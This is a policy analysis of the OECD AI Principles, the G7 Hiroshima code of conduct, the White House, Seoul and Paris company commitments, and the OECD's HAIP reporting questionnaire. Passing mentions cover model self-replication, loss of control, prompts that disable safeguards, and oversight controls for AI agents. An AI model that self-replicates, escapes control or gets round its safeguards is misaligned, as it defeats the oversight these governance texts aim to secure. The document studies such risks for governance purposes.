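Governments outside the group have also made AI policy. Tyler's *Initiatives by 62 Governments According to the OECD.AI Website* shows that China, India and Kenya were in the policy database by August 2022. On a crude comparison of the 2024 figures, the Adherents and the EU had reported about 18 initiatives each, and the other 23 or so jurisdictions about seven each. The Principles' influence could explain part of the gap, but so could wealth, since most Adherents are rich countries with large administrations. Few developing countries are Adherents, but developing countries accounted for more than half of newly adopted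 national strategies in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report*, an annual survey unrelated to the OECD's Index.

Similarity between a government's AI policy and the OECD Principles is also weak evidence that the Principles influenced it. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) analysed 84 documents from governments, companies and other bodies, most of them older than the OECD's text. Transparency appeared in 73 of them, and fairness, responsibility and privacy were also common. A government that included transparency in its AI policy in 2020 could have taken the idea from many other sources. The European Commission's expert group published ethics guidelines in April 2019, a month before the OECD adopted its Principles, and EU legislators cite those guidelines in the AI Act. The Act's transparency rules may well resemble principle 1.3 without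 being based on it.

Better evidence comes from documents that name the OECD as their source or copy its distinctive wording. The definitions meet this standard. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, also does, because it credits the OECD for its definition of an AI system. In the British government's 2023 white paper on AI regulation, ministers wrote that their five principles built on the OECD's. The OECD's 2024 report also cites national strategies from Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye, and guidelines for public bodies in Denmark and Ireland. These examples are somewhat weaker evidence because governments were telling the OECD how useful they had found the OECD's own text.

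Most of the remaining examples are vocabulary and voluntary guidance. NIST's framework is optional, and the British principles created no new legal duties. What governments have borrowed for binding law is definitions, which determine which systems a law covers but not what anyone must do. As its 2021 draft shows, the EU would have regulated AI even with a different definition. The OECD's influence on the wording of AI law is therefore well documented, but its influence on the decision to legislate, or on the duties in the laws, is mostly unproven.

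### The precedent of 1980

Seven years may be too short to judge. In September 1980 the OECD Council adopted guidelines on privacy and the movement of personal data across borders, also as a non-binding Recommendation. Under their eight principles, organisations should, for example, collect personal data only by lawful and fair means, state the purpose, keep the data secure, and let people see and correct their data.

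Several countries later turned these principles into law, and some acknowledged the source in the statute. The preamble to Australia's Privacy Act 1988 cites the OECD Recommendation and Australia's decision to take part in it. The long title of New Zealand's Privacy Act 1993 gives the law's purpose as protecting privacy "in general accordance with" the guidelines. Japan's general privacy law, passed in 2003, also reflects them. The three laws came eight, 13 and 23 years after the guidelines.

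The precedent has limits. Sweden, West Germany and France had passed data protection laws before 1980, so the guidelines partly summarised existing practice. The Council of Europe opened a binding data protection treaty for signature in 1981, and later EU law draws more on that treaty than on the OECD guidelines. The United States also accepted the guidelines, but it passed no comprehensive privacy law for private companies in the following four decades. The guidelines gave legislatures that already wanted a privacy law a text to work from, but did little to persuade others to pass one.

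The two texts also differ in how easily they can be made into law, which matters for the forecast. A legislator could turn "let people see their data" into a legal right with little further thought, but an instruction to pose no "unreasonable" safety risks is much harder to legislate because someone still has to decide what is reasonable for each kind of system.

### Are the principles too general?

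Critics of AI ethics made this objection soon after the OECD published its text. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) compares AI with medicine, where broad ethical principles do have some effect. Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health. They also have a long professional history, tested methods for applying principles to cases, and licensing bodies and courts that can punish them. AI developers have much less of all this, and their first loyalty may be to an employer. Mittelstadt also argues that agreement on words such as "fairness" can hide deep political disagreement about what they require. Jobin and colleagues' findings support this, since the 84 documents differed over what the same principle meant, whom it addressed and how to apply it.

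Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020) compares 22 guidelines and focuses on enforcement, which most of them lack. It cites a 2018 experiment in which McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers a series of workplace dilemmas. Some participants first read the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, and their answers did not differ noticeably from those of the others. This is some evidence that publishing good principles is not enough. But reading a code once before a survey is a weak treatment, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of a text that an employer builds into its procedures over several years.

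The governments' answers in 2024 support the critics' central point that it is hard to derive measures from the principles. If ministries with legal and technical staff have difficulty doing so, a small company will probably have more.

Defenders can reply that the principles were always meant to be supplemented by detailed rules. On this view, the principles are valuable because they give governments shared terms before they write those rules, which makes the rules more likely to be compatible. For example, a company that sells the same product in France and Singapore saves effort if both governments mean roughly the same thing by "AI system", "deployer" or "lifecycle". EU legislators gave a similar reason in recital 12, which ties their definition of an AI system to the work of international organisations for the sake of legal certainty and convergence.

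The reply is convincing on scope and terminology, but much less so on conduct. According to Stanford HAI, governments acted on AI in 2025 "but not in the same direction": the EU's first bans took effect, the United States moved towards deregulation, and Japan, South Korea and Italy each passed national AI laws. All had accepted the same ten principles, so a company that knows a government is an Adherent still has to look up what that government requires.

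## What does the G7 Hiroshima code of conduct ask of AI developers?

The G7's Hiroshima code is meant for AI developers, which can include universities and public bodies as well as companies. It asks them to follow 11 actions "in a manner that is commensurate to the risks". This means they should do more for riskier systems, but they estimate the risks themselves.

In the preamble, the G7 calls it "not acceptable" to build or release advanced AI in a way that weakens democratic values, does particular harm to people or communities, helps terrorists, encourages criminal use, or creates "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". This is the preamble's one general prohibition and the closest the code comes to a red line, but the G7 did not define "substantial", and none of the 11 actions refers back to the prohibition.

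The actions contain many qualifiers. The word "appropriate" occurs about 30 times in eight pages, in a few places to describe the proper use of a model but mostly to limit what a developer should do.

### The code and the guiding principles

The G7 published the code on 30 October 2023 alongside the *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, which has nearly the same preamble and almost identical headings for its 11 principles. The two documents differ mostly in the text under the headings. Only the code lists the risks that developers should test for, sets out the contents of a transparency report, and covers staff training and programmes to detect insider threats. The principles are for organisations "developing and using" advanced AI, whereas the code is for developers.

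The code is more detailed than the G7 principles but sometimes less strict. Under the principles, organisations should not build systems in ways that "enable criminal misuse", but the code uses "promote" instead of "enable". A model that helps fraudsters write phishing emails enables crime, though its developer hardly promotes it. Organisations should also support appropriate transparency about training datasets under the principles, whereas the code lists transparency as only one of several data measures they "could" take.

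In the *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors* of December 2023, the G7's digital ministers extended the 11 principles to everyone who designs, deploys, provides or uses advanced AI, "when and as relevant and appropriate". They acknowledged that only developers can carry out some elements. For example, a hospital that buys a diagnostic model can watch for errors and report them, but it cannot secure model files that it does not hold. The ministers added a twelfth principle, under which AI actors should improve their own digital literacy and, where appropriate, other people's. They also encouraged AI actors to share information about new risks.

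This widening was smaller than it sounds, because the October principles already applied to all AI actors "when and as applicable". The ministers did not change the code, so its detailed guidance is still written for developers.

### Assessing and reducing risk

Under Action 1, the longest of the code's 11 actions, developers should identify, evaluate and mitigate risks throughout a system's lifecycle. In practice, this means testing the system, fixing the problems found, and documenting both. Developers should combine internal and independent external testing and use a mix of methods, such as red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. They should test in secure environments and at several checkpoints, particularly before release. They should also seek to keep traceable records of datasets, processes and decisions.

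The G7 named seven groups of risks for these tests:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as a model that lowers the barriers to designing or acquiring a weapon;
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities;
- risks to health and safety, including from models that use tools, control physical systems or interfere with critical infrastructure;
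- models that copy themselves ("self-replicating") or train other models;
- risks to society, individuals and communities, such as harmful bias and violations of privacy law;
- threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation;
- an event that sets off a chain reaction and harms up to an entire city, field of activity or community.

Much of this list comes from the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), a set of company promises that the Biden administration announced that July. At the time, the administration also said it would work with allies on an international code of conduct. The first five items follow the American list closely, sometimes word for word. The G7 added references to nuclear weapons, critical infrastructure and models that train other models, along with the last two items.

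The G7 also softened the instruction that goes with the list. The American companies promised to give their listed risks "significant attention", while under the code organisations "commit to devote attention" to the risks "as appropriate". A developer could therefore decide that self-replication is irrelevant to its model and not test for it. This would be sensible for a simple image generator and much less sensible for a model that writes and runs its own software, but the code leaves the decision to the developer in both cases. The verb "commit" is odd in a document that no organisation had signed, and is probably left over from the American text, in which companies were making commitments.

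The 2023 list does not include loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, although it does include the closely related risk of self-replication. The G7 has since given loss of control more prominence. At an online meeting of digital ministers on 20 October 2026, the French chair's statement mentioned cyber risks, malicious use and unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control (春夏冬, 2026, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*). The ministers discussed measures that developers could take at every stage, before and after release, in language close to that of Action 1. They also considered a high-level group to co-ordinate the G7's work on frontier models, but did not decide to create one.

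Under Action 2, developers should monitor their systems after release for vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse, and take "appropriate action". The G7 only encourages them to consider ways for outsiders to report problems, such as bounties, contests or prizes. The companies at the White House went further, committing to set up such schemes or include their AI systems in existing ones.

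Action 2 is hardest to follow for developers that publish their model weights, the numbers learned in training that let anyone run a copy of the model. These developers can announce a flaw and release a corrected version, but they cannot fix or recall the copies others have downloaded. The G7 did not mention this problem.

### Public reports

Under Action 3, developers should publish a transparency report for every significant new release. It should include, for example, details of the evaluations for safety, security, societal and human rights risks; the model's capacities and limitations; its effects on matters such as bias and privacy; and the results of red teaming on whether the model was fit to leave development. The report should be clear enough for deployers and users to interpret the model's output.

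As written, this goes slightly further than the White House commitments, which let companies leave out evaluations of dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to publish. The G7 included no such exception, though the words "for example" give developers much the same freedom. A fair reason to allow some freedom is that a full account of how testers got a model to help with a weapon could teach others how to do it.

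The G7 set no date for publishing the report. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024), a review of disclosure rules, compares the dates on which OpenAI released two models and published their system cards, its name for these reports. OpenAI published the card for o1-preview on the day it released the model. It released GPT-4o on 14 May 2024 and published the card on 8 August, about 12 weeks later. Both timetables would be consistent with Action 3, but a business considering GPT-4o in June 2024 would not yet have had a system card to read.

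Action 3 also applies only to released models. A developer that keeps a powerful model for its own staff has nothing to report under it, even if the model writes much of the company's software. Action 1 covers the whole lifecycle, so it still applies to such a model, but the public would not see the test results.

### Sharing information and reporting incidents

Action 4 asks developers only to "work towards" responsible information sharing and incident reporting. This includes sharing evaluation reports and information about security and safety risks, intended or unintended dangerous capabilities, and attempts to get around safeguards with other developers, governments, civil society and academia. Developers should share with public authorities "as appropriate", and the reporting should protect intellectual property.

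The G7 put several different activities under Action 4. If someone discovers a prompt that switches off a model's safeguards, the developer may want to warn its competitors within hours so that they can check their own models. If someone has already used the model to commit a crime, the developer has to cut off that person's access, and an authority will need a fuller account, perhaps weeks later. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body of large AI developers, distinguishes between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, and warns that treating them as one thing produces mechanisms poorly suited to their purpose. The warning applies fairly well to Action 4, where the G7 did not define an incident, say which incidents are serious enough to report, or name an authority to receive the reports.

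It also matters when developers share what they know. Pistillo and Stix, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed the Hiroshima code, the OECD principles, the White House commitments and a similar Canadian code. They found that none required developers to share information about dangerous capabilities before deployment. The G7 wrote that sharing should cover attempts to circumvent safeguards "across the AI lifecycle", so early disclosure would be consistent with Action 4. But a developer that told its government about a dangerous capability only on the day of release would not clearly have departed from it.

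### Governance policies

Under Action 5, developers should have policies for managing risk, mechanisms to carry them out, and training so that staff know their duties. The G7 uses firmer wording than usual about publication, saying that organisations "are expected to" establish and disclose their governance policies. Organisations should also disclose, where appropriate, privacy policies that cover personal data, users' prompts and the system's outputs.

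The G7 said little about what a risk policy should contain, beyond a process for identifying, assessing, preventing and addressing risks. A company might meet this request with a short statement that a committee reviews every new model, or with a long document that specifies which safeguards it will add as its models become more capable. Some companies have voluntarily written the longer kind. Pistillo and Stix examined the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind from late 2024 and concluded that companies were promising significantly more detailed information about capabilities under such policies than under external commitments or law.

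### Security and AI-generated content

Action 6 is among the more concrete parts of the code. Developers should store and work with model weights in a secure environment, limit access to them, manage software vulnerabilities, and review their defences regularly. They should also have a programme for detecting insider threats, such as an employee who copies the weights for a competitor. This programme should match the protection that the organisation gives its most valuable trade secrets. The G7's wording of this standard also comes almost unchanged from the White House commitments.

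The G7's stated aim for Action 6 is to prevent "unsanctioned release" and unauthorised access, so it doesn't discourage companies from deliberately publishing their models' weights.

Action 7 aims to help people recognise AI-generated content. Where technically feasible, developers should use watermarks (signals embedded in the content) or other records of where the content came from. These should identify the service or model, but need not identify the user. Developers should also try to build tools that let people check whether content came from the developer's system. The American companies had limited their promise to audio and visual content, and had exempted material such as the default voices of AI assistants. The G7 included neither limit, so Action 7 appears to cover text too. Watermarks in text are easier to remove by rewriting, and a developer of a text model could reasonably argue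 about what is "technically feasible".

### Research, standards and data

The other four actions are less demanding. Under Action 8, organisations commit to research and investment in safety, security and trust, including work on protecting children, avoiding bias and reducing environmental harm. Under Action 9, they should prioritise AI systems that address the world's greatest challenges, notably the climate crisis, global health and education, and should work with community groups to decide what to tackle. The G7 did not suggest what share of a budget should go to either action, so a company that mainly sells office software could claim to follow Action 9 on the basis of one health project.

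Action 10 encourages developers to help write international technical standards and, where appropriate, to use them, for example in testing, watermarking and cybersecurity. These standards could eventually make up for some of the vagueness elsewhere in the code, because they can specify how to run a test in a way that a G7 text cannot.

Action 11 covers data, privacy and intellectual property. The G7 encourages organisations to manage the quality of their training data to reduce harmful bias, to test or adjust their systems so that they do not reveal confidential information, and to adopt safeguards to respect copyright. The action does not address the main dispute between developers and authors, which is whether a company needs permission to train a model on copyrighted works. It ends with a reminder that organisations should comply with the law, so whether they need permission depends on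 the country.

### What the code leaves open

A developer's testers might find, shortly before release, that a new model gives untrained people noticeable help with dangerous biology. The developer has already followed part of Action 1 by running the test. It should then mitigate the risk, for instance by training the model to refuse such requests, and document what it did. It should also mention the result in its transparency report and, as appropriate, inform the authorities.

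The code does not settle whether a developer may release the model if its refusals work 99 times out of 100. Testing and mitigation should seek to ensure that systems "do not pose unreasonable risks", and the preamble rules out "substantial" ones, but the G7 set no threshold for either word. It required no particular test, so another developer with an equally capable model might have run an easier one and found no problem. It also listed no conditions under which a developer must delay or cancel a release, so one company could release the model while another held back an identical one for a year, and both could say that they follow the code.

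The G7 set no deadline for reporting incidents either. If someone got past the model's refusals after launch, the developer could inform the authorities the next day, six months later, or not at all if it decided that telling them was not "appropriate".

The state of the science explains some of these gaps. In the White House commitments, the companies called the evaluation of models "an open area of scientific inquiry", and if the G7 had chosen figures in October 2023, they might have become outdated. Many of the White House promises, for example, apply only to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", which the text defines by reference to GPT-4, Claude 2 and a few others. If the frontier stays fixed at those models, the promises now cover models that nobody would call advanced, but if it moves with the industry, a model slightly weaker than the market leader is exempt.

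This defence justifies leaving out numbers better than it justifies leaving out procedures. The G7 did not need settled science to ask for incident reports within a certain number of days, or to ask each developer to write down in advance what result would stop a release. Less than seven months later, 16 companies promised to specify such results in advance.

The G7 could still fill the gaps, because it described the code as a "living document", and its leaders said both texts would be reviewed when they welcomed them. But companies' public reports were still based on the 2023 code in November 2026, according to *Inside AI risk management*, an article by OECD staff (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026). The OECD has updated its questionnaire for newer developments such as AI agents.

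### The White House and Seoul commitments

The White House commitments came three months before the code. In May 2024, Britain and South Korea announced the other main set of company promises, which the UK government published as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

| | White House, 2023 | Hiroshima code, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Seven companies in July, eight more in September | Nobody; the G7 calls on developers to follow it | 16 companies at first, with others by February 2025 |
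| What they promise | Eight commitments, including red teaming, security for unreleased weights and public reports | 11 actions on similar subjects, plus governance policies and intellectual property | To assess severe risks and publish a safety framework |
| Are thresholds required? | No | No | Yes, but each company sets its own |
| When must a release stop? | Not specified | Not specified | When the company cannot keep risks below its thresholds |
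| Who follows up? | No named body | The OECD publishes voluntary reports, but does not verify them | No named body; companies inform the public and, "as appropriate", their home governments |

The three texts overlap a good deal. The Seoul signatories reaffirmed most of the White House promises in an introductory paragraph, and Pistillo and Stix counted nine companies that had signed both, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The eight companies that joined the White House commitments in September 2023 were a more mixed group, which included the chipmaker Nvidia and the software firms Adobe and Salesforce (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). The Seoul list is more international. According to the text archived by AGORA (2024), a database of AI policy documents, the first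 16 signatories included organisations based outside the G7, such as Zhipu.ai from China and two from the United Arab Emirates.

The main advance at Seoul was the threshold, the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Each company promised to define its thresholds, explain how it chose them, and give specific examples. It should then check how close its models are to those thresholds. "In the extreme", it will not develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risk below them. The developer with the biology result should therefore base its release decision on a rule it published earlier, and outsiders can compare the decision with the rule.

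The company still controls most of this process. It chooses the threshold, with advice from its home government only "as appropriate", and decides whether a model has crossed it. It may also change its approach later if it publicly explains why, so a company under commercial pressure could raise its threshold without breaking the letter of its promise. The Seoul commitments are also narrower than the code. They focus on severe risks, do not cover copyright, and set no deadline for reporting incidents.

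On 9 November 2026, six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups or their leaders signed the Paris call for AI safety and security. In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories credit the Hiroshima process and the Seoul commitments with laying the groundwork. They agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. They also agree to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent third-party evaluation, which goes well beyond the code's request for some external testing. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the signatories also promised shutdown mechanisms, but the French safety group CeSIA said that the call lacks teeth.

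The first signatories included only two G7 members, Canada and France, and did not include Google or Meta. The list remains open to new signatories. The signatories said "tangible and immediate results" on incident reporting were urgent, three years after the G7 had asked developers to work towards such reporting.

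## How does the reporting framework work?

The reporting framework is an online questionnaire that the OECD drafted in 2024 and largely rewrote for version 2.0 in 2026.

### The 2024 pilot

The OECD Secretariat wrote the first draft between March 2024, the month of the Trento Declaration, and July 2024. The G7's digital working group oversaw the work, and a task force advised on the questions. Bogen and colleagues count 17 member organisations in the task force.

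According to the UK government, the 20 organisations that tested the draft came from Canada, Denmark, Germany, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. So none came from two G7 countries, France and Italy, although Italy held the G7 presidency. The UK government says the test began on 9 July, but the OECD says 19 July.

The OECD Secretariat's draft, *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), followed the code action by action and reprinted the relevant passage above each group of questions. It mixed yes-or-no questions, tick boxes and open text. After each action, participants could comment on how clear the questions were and how much time and consultation the answers required. The first three actions alone had at least 20 numbered questions, and participants had to submit everything in a single session.

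Ministers discussed the results at Cernobbio in Italy on 15 October 2024, and that December the Secretariat summarised the feedback in the OECD's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024). By then, the G7 had announced that the OECD would streamline the draft text, build a better online form, propose a brand for participating organisations, and compare the draft with other reporting schemes to avoid duplication.

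The finished version 1 is shorter. The OECD regrouped the questions under seven themes, left out the excerpts from the code, and merged many yes-or-no questions with their follow-ups. It also replaced the tick boxes with open text, but partly reversed this change fifteen months later in version 2.0.

Because the OECD had promised to keep the answers confidential, the pilot could test whether companies understood the questions but not how candidly they would answer in public.

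### Filing a report

To be eligible, a company must be based in a member of the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or in an Adherent to the Recommendation. In January 2026, Bogen and colleagues listed 13 Friends Group countries whose organisations the rules appeared to exclude, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates. The list also included Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus, but their eligibility is unclear because they belong to the EU, which is itself an Adherent. The OECD's published rules do not define "based", so a developer with headquarters in Abu Dhabi and a subsidiary in Paris would have to ask whether it qualifies.

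Under version 1, a staff member opened an account with a name, job title and work email address, which the OECD used to authenticate the answers. In version 2.0, staff can save a draft and return to it later, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page. They can also circulate a Word copy among colleagues, but the OECD accepts answers only through the online form. The OECD asks companies to leave out confidential and proprietary information.

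The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* estimates that the whole questionnaire takes three to four hours, depending on how easily the company can gather the information. This looks optimistic for a large developer. Some reports in the first round ran to 60 pages, and a company's lawyers will usually want to read such a document before it is published.

The rules require an answer to every question. The new questionnaire, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, marks required questions with an asterisk, and many of these offer "Not applicable" as an option. Question 13, on how a company monitors and responds to incidents and misuse after release, has no asterisk in the Word copy. This may be an oversight, since a whole action of the code covers that subject.

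Finally, the company attests to its answers. Version 1, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has a box at the end confirming that the information is "accurate and truthful at the time of submission". The Word copy of version 2.0 has no such box, but the OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions* for the new version still lists attestation as a requirement.

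The attestation applies only to the information a company provides, so a report can mislead readers by omission even if every statement in it is true. For example, a company could describe nine successful tests and leave out one that went badly. The rules also set no minimum rank for the person who attests, so a company can file a report without the signature of a director or senior executive.

### What the Secretariat checks

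The Secretariat checks three things, and all three are formal.

| Check | Example that should fail | Example that should pass |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation is based in an eligible jurisdiction | A developer based only in Vietnam | A school in South Korea |
| It has answered all the questions | An empty field | "Not applicable", or one vague sentence |
| Its supporting materials, such as links, are accessible | A link to a deleted page | A link that opens a page with little bearing on the question |

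The Secretariat does not assess the substance of any answer. The OECD may request extra reports between the yearly ones and supporting information that it will not publish, but the rules do not specify what the Secretariat would do with the unpublished information.

There is a reasonable case for not verifying companies' claims about their safety work. The Secretariat would need technical staff and access to the companies' models, and a favourable result would look like a certificate, which the OECD does not want to issue. But the Secretariat could do somewhat more than it does now without verifying claims. An official with no technical training could send back an answer that does not address the question or that links to a marketing page.

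### Publication, the HAIP Brand and the yearly update

After the check, the OECD publishes the full report on its website. It also lists the company under the HAIP Brand, which the G7 asked for after the pilot. In practice, the brand is a web page with the names, logos and reports of organisations that have committed to the code and completed the questionnaire. A customer who does not read the conditions could easily mistake a listing for an OECD endorsement. The OECD may remove an organisation from the page, for example if its conduct does not match its report.

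The first deadline was 15 April 2025, according to the OECD's *How the G7's new AI reporting framework could shape the future* (2025), and since then companies have been able to report at any time. It is less clear how firmly the OECD expects them to report again. The published rules require companies to complete the questionnaire at least every 12 months or risk removal from the list. But when the OECD (2026) announced version 2.0, it wrote only that organisations "are invited to" update their reports annually.

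Even a report filed on time can be out of date for most of the year. If a developer reports in June and releases a much more capable model in July, it doesn't have to cover the new model until the following June, unless the OECD asks for an extra report. Bogen and colleagues suggest tying updates to events instead, such as a major incident or a significant jump in capability. This would suit the large developers better, though someone would have to decide what counts as significant.

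### The questions in version 1

The seven themes of version 1 cut across the code's 11 actions. Action 10, on technical standards, comes up under five of them.

| Theme | Questions | Actions covered | Example of a subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | 1, 4, 6, 10 | How the organisation defines an unreasonable risk |
| 2. Risk management and information security | 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 | Protection of model weights |
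| 3. Transparency reporting | 5 | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | Sources of training data |
| 4. Governance and incident management | 8 | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 | Sharing information about incidents |
| 5. Content authentication and provenance | 2 | 7, 10 | Watermarks |
| 6. Research and investment in safety | 4 | 1, 7, 8 | Research on environmental risks |
| 7. Human and global interests | 4 | 9 | Digital literacy projects |

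The 39 questions required companies to address more than 39 subjects, because the OECD often combined several in one question. Question 1e, for example, covers risk metrics and their caveats, whether outsiders can report vulnerabilities, and whether the company rewards people who do. All three share one text box, so a company could fill it with a good paragraph about metrics and overlook the other two.

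Companies answer nearly all the questions in free text. The exception is 1d, a yes-or-no question about whether the company uses incident reports, including those of other organisations, to help identify risks. Readers learn very little from a yes alone, since it could mean that the company reviews an incident database every day or that it read a newspaper article someone forwarded.

### What version 2.0 changed

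The OECD tested version 2.0 with organisations from seven countries, this time choosing model developers, application developers and deployers. Version 2.0 keeps the seven themes but reduces the number of questions from 39 to 31. The OECD calls it streamlined, which is only partly accurate because the 31 questions have more than 40 lettered follow-ups. However, companies can answer many of these in seconds by ticking boxes.

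The main change is that the framework now combines tick boxes with free text. In Question 21, which is typical, a company first ticks the bodies involved in overseeing AI risk, such as the board of directors or an independent advisory body, and then describes which of them only advise and which decide. OECD staff explain in *Inside AI risk management* that readers can now see both how many organisations report a practice and how they carry it out.

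#### Roles

Companies begin by selecting one or more roles. In the earlier example, the firm that sells the invoice-paying agent would respond as an application developer, and the small business that runs the agent would respond as a deployer. Everyone receives the same questionnaire, but each question has a label showing the roles for which the OECD recommends it.

The OECD's labels recommend 22 of the 31 questions for deployers and 30 for each of the two kinds of developer. Only model developers get the question on sources of training data, and only application developers and deployers get the one on telling users that they are dealing with an AI system. Because the labels are only recommendations, a deployer with no reward scheme for people who report flaws still has to select "Not applicable" on question 4, which the OECD recommends only for developers.

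#### AI agents

Version 1 had no question on AI agents. In version 2.0, companies state whether they build or use "systems that can autonomously plan/act or use tools" (question 14). Those that do select the kinds of control they apply: limits on what the agent can do, human oversight or a way to interrupt it, monitoring, and logs of its actions. They can also select "Not currently implemented", which lets them report a gap without writing a sentence about it. Elsewhere, companies can report that they assess risks from several agents interacting, or that they can revoke an agent's authority after release.

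According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, 26 of the first 31 organisations to report under version 2.0 build or deploy agents, and 20 of those 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks.

#### Systemic and intolerable risk

In version 1, the OECD asked how companies worked with others on "systemic risks" but did not define the term. Question 6 of version 2.0 replaces it with risks that could have "broad and potentially cascading socio-economic impacts". This is clearer, and closer to the chain reaction in the code's list of risks. The question is still about collaboration, so a company ticks the groups it works with, always or from time to time, and gives examples, but it does not have to name any systemic risk that its products could cause.

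In Question 1A, the OECD goes further than the code by asking how a company defines "thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, may be considered 'unreasonable'". Companies may add examples of situations in which their systems could pose an intolerable risk. The OECD took the idea of thresholds largely from the Seoul commitments, which it cites in a footnote, so companies that never signed those commitments now have to address thresholds too.

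Companies do not have to adopt formal thresholds; the OECD lets them describe their policies or decision criteria instead. This is sensible for an eight-person firm that sells transcription software, but developers of frontier models have the same option. Even so, readers can now look in one place to see whether a large developer has named a stopping point, and an evasive answer would be fairly easy to spot.

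The OECD also drew on other voluntary texts. Question 20 covers publishing statistics about how people use AI, which the code does not request. For this question, the OECD cites the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, a separate set of promises for AI companies.

### Red teaming, from the code to the questionnaire

Red teaming is a good test of how fully a published report reflects the code. The G7 mentions it twice in the code, in Action 1 as a testing method and in Action 3 as a source of results to publish.

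In the OECD's pilot, participants ticked the kinds of testing they used, with red teaming first on the list, and then described how they conducted this testing to evaluate a system's "fitness for moving beyond the development stage". That phrase comes from Action 3, where it refers to results, but the Secretariat used it in a question about method.

Version 1 removed the tick boxes and made red teaming an example of testing. Question 1c reads "Describe how your organization conducts testing (e.g., red-teaming)" and continues with the same phrase about fitness. A company that only ran standard benchmarks could answer it without mentioning red teaming. Under question 3a, companies stated whether their public documents included red-teaming results, but they did not have to put the results in the report.

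In question 2 of version 2.0, companies tick internal red teaming, independent third-party red teaming, or both, and state whether a national AI safety institute took part. In 2.A, they describe how they decide to deploy a system, including who has the authority to do so and what evidence that person or body needs. In 15.A, companies that publish a summary of red-teaming results tick a box and add a link.

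Here is how an imaginary model developer might answer, once with little effort and once with a lot. The figures are invented.

| Question | Minimal answer | Full answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1c (version 1) | The company red-teams every major model before release and fixes serious problems. | Six employees and an outside firm spent four weeks seeking help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, partly with the safeguards switched off. With the safeguards on, they succeeded in 40 of 1,000 attempts, and in 3 of 1,000 after retraining. They tested only in English. |
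| 2 (version 2.0) | Ticks internal red teaming | Ticks internal and third-party red teaming, reports that a national institute took part, and names the tools |
| 2.A (version 2.0) | Senior management approves each release after reviewing the tests. | Names the committee that decides, the test result that would block a release, who can overrule the committee, and the stages of a gradual launch |
| 15.A (version 2.0) | Leaves the box on red-teaming results empty | Ticks the box and links to a summary |

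If the company is eligible and completes the other questions, both versions would pass the Secretariat's check. The minimal answers are short, but they leave no fields empty. The full answers might even have more trouble passing, because one of their links might be broken.

A hospital that wants to use the model can learn from the full answer to 1c that the safeguards sometimes fail and that the developer has no evidence about French or Japanese. It would learn little from the minimal answer, which would fit almost any developer.

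Version 2.0 makes the minimal report somewhat more useful, because a reader can see at once that the box for third-party red teaming is empty and compare this with other developers' reports. The trade-off is that version 2.0 has no question devoted to how a company conducts its red teaming, so the developer would have to fit the four weeks, the 1,000 attempts and the missing languages into a more general answer, such as the one on risk management across the lifecycle. A tick for third-party red teaming could mean two days with a consultant or three months with a specialist team.

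The OECD's definition of red teaming in version 2.0 is also a problem, because two companies could tick the same box after testing entirely different things. A footnote describes internal red teaming as imitating an adversary's attack on "an enterprise's security posture". This is the older meaning from cybersecurity, where testers try to break into a company's network. It is a poor fit for testing whether a model will give instructions for making a toxin, although such testing is central to what the G7 had in mind in Action 1.

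### Open questions or structured ones

Open questions suit a scheme that accepts reports from both frontier developers and tiny consultancies, because each can describe what it does. What a company chooses to write about is also informative. Bogen and colleagues found that this flexibility helped a wide range of organisations take part in the first round, but made their reports hard to compare. It also created extra work for companies, which had to decide how much to write and what to include. The researchers recommended mixing structured and open questions, and the OECD did so.

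Companies can tell from the tick boxes in version 2.0 what a good answer looks like, because almost every box describes a respectable practice. The OECD has not fully solved this problem. Question 2 lists well over a dozen such practices, from bug reports to impact assessments, and a company that does a little of each can tick them all. In the first round, Bogen and colleagues had trouble telling practices that companies had already introduced from those they were only planning or trying out. Tick boxes make this even harder, unless the company explains its answers in the text.

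Companies may also differ in how much they want to be compared. A developer with strong practices gains if customers can see it is ahead of its rivals, while one with weaker practices has reason to prefer open-ended questions, which make answers harder to compare. Because the scheme is voluntary, the OECD will lose some of the companies whose reports would be most interesting if it makes comparison too uncomfortable.

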